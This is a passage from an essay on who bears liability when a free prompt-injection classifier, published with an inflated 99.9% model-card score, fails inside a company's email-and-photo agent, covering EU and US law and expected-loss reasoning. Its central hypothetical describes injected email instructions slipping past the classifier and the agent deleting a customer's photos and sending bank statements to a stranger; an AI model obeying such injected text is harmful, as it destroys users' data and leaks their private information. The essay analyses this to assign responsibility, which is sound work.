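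In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most such systems, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A delay would not change who is responsible for a free component, but a company should check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Claims for damage depend mostly on contracts and state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that make deceptive claims. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. Many model cards have a similar problem, but because Workado was a company selling a service, the case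 gives little guidance about an unpaid developer who publishes an inflated score.

### When a volunteer's classifier fails inside a company's agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that sorts household email and photos. Its only protection against prompt injection is a free classifier built by an unpaid developer. The classifier's model card lists 99.9% accuracy but omits that nobody tested it on emails. An email with injected instructions gets past the classifier, and the agent deletes a customer's family photos and sends bank statements to a stranger.

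In the EU, the customer could claim compensation from the company for the photos under the new directive, and the company couldn't avoid liability by blaming the developer or citing a disclaimer in its own terms. A claim over the leaked statements would need a different legal basis, such as data-protection law. The developer would owe nothing under the directive.

Many open-source developers think this is the right result. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* recounts critics' warnings, made while the EU was drafting the Act, that its rules could deter people from releasing their work. The worry is reasonable. If 500 companies use the classifier, and each has a 2% chance per year of a $200,000 loss from its failures, the expected losses total $2 million a year. No volunteer could pay that, and any sensible one would take the classifier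 down. For each company, the expected loss is $4,000 a year. If two days of testing cost $1,500 and halve the risk, the company can expect to save money in the first year.

The company was also in a much better position than the developer to prevent this failure. It knew the classifier would read emails and could have tested it on some. It also decided that the agent could delete photos without asking. The developer may not have known that the company existed.

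The developer still bears some responsibility, because calling the classifier a safeguard and publishing a score of 99.9% gave people a reason to rely on it. Only the developer knew where the test texts came from, and adding "not tested on emails" would have taken a minute. If each of the 500 companies had to discover the omission through its own two days of testing, together they would spend $750,000. It makes sense to put a duty on whoever can meet it most easily, and for disclosing facts about the training and tests, that is nearly always the releaser.

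So the company should pay for the customer's losses and for most of the checking, while the developer should answer for whether the model card was honest. How much blame the developer deserves depends on what they knew. A developer who reported a real result without realising that emails would be harder made an ordinary mistake, but one who had read a bug report showing that the classifier missed nearly every attack in emails, and left the card unchanged, misled people. An unpaid developer can reasonably decline to fix the classifier, but they should still mention the fault.

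I would not extend this to a legal duty of upkeep or compensation for volunteers.

The threat of lawsuits would probably silence careful developers first, because they pay attention to the law. Hubs and framework maintainers can enforce honesty more gently by adding a warning to a misleading model card or choosing a different default safeguard.

The case is harder when the freelancer installs the same classifier directly, with no company involved. Nobody in the chain has made any money, and neither European law offers much help. The freelancer can't spread the loss over thousands of customers and may not know how to test a classifier. Putting the costs on those who profit doesn't protect such users, who depend much more on an accurate model card and on a hub that warns them when the card is wrong.
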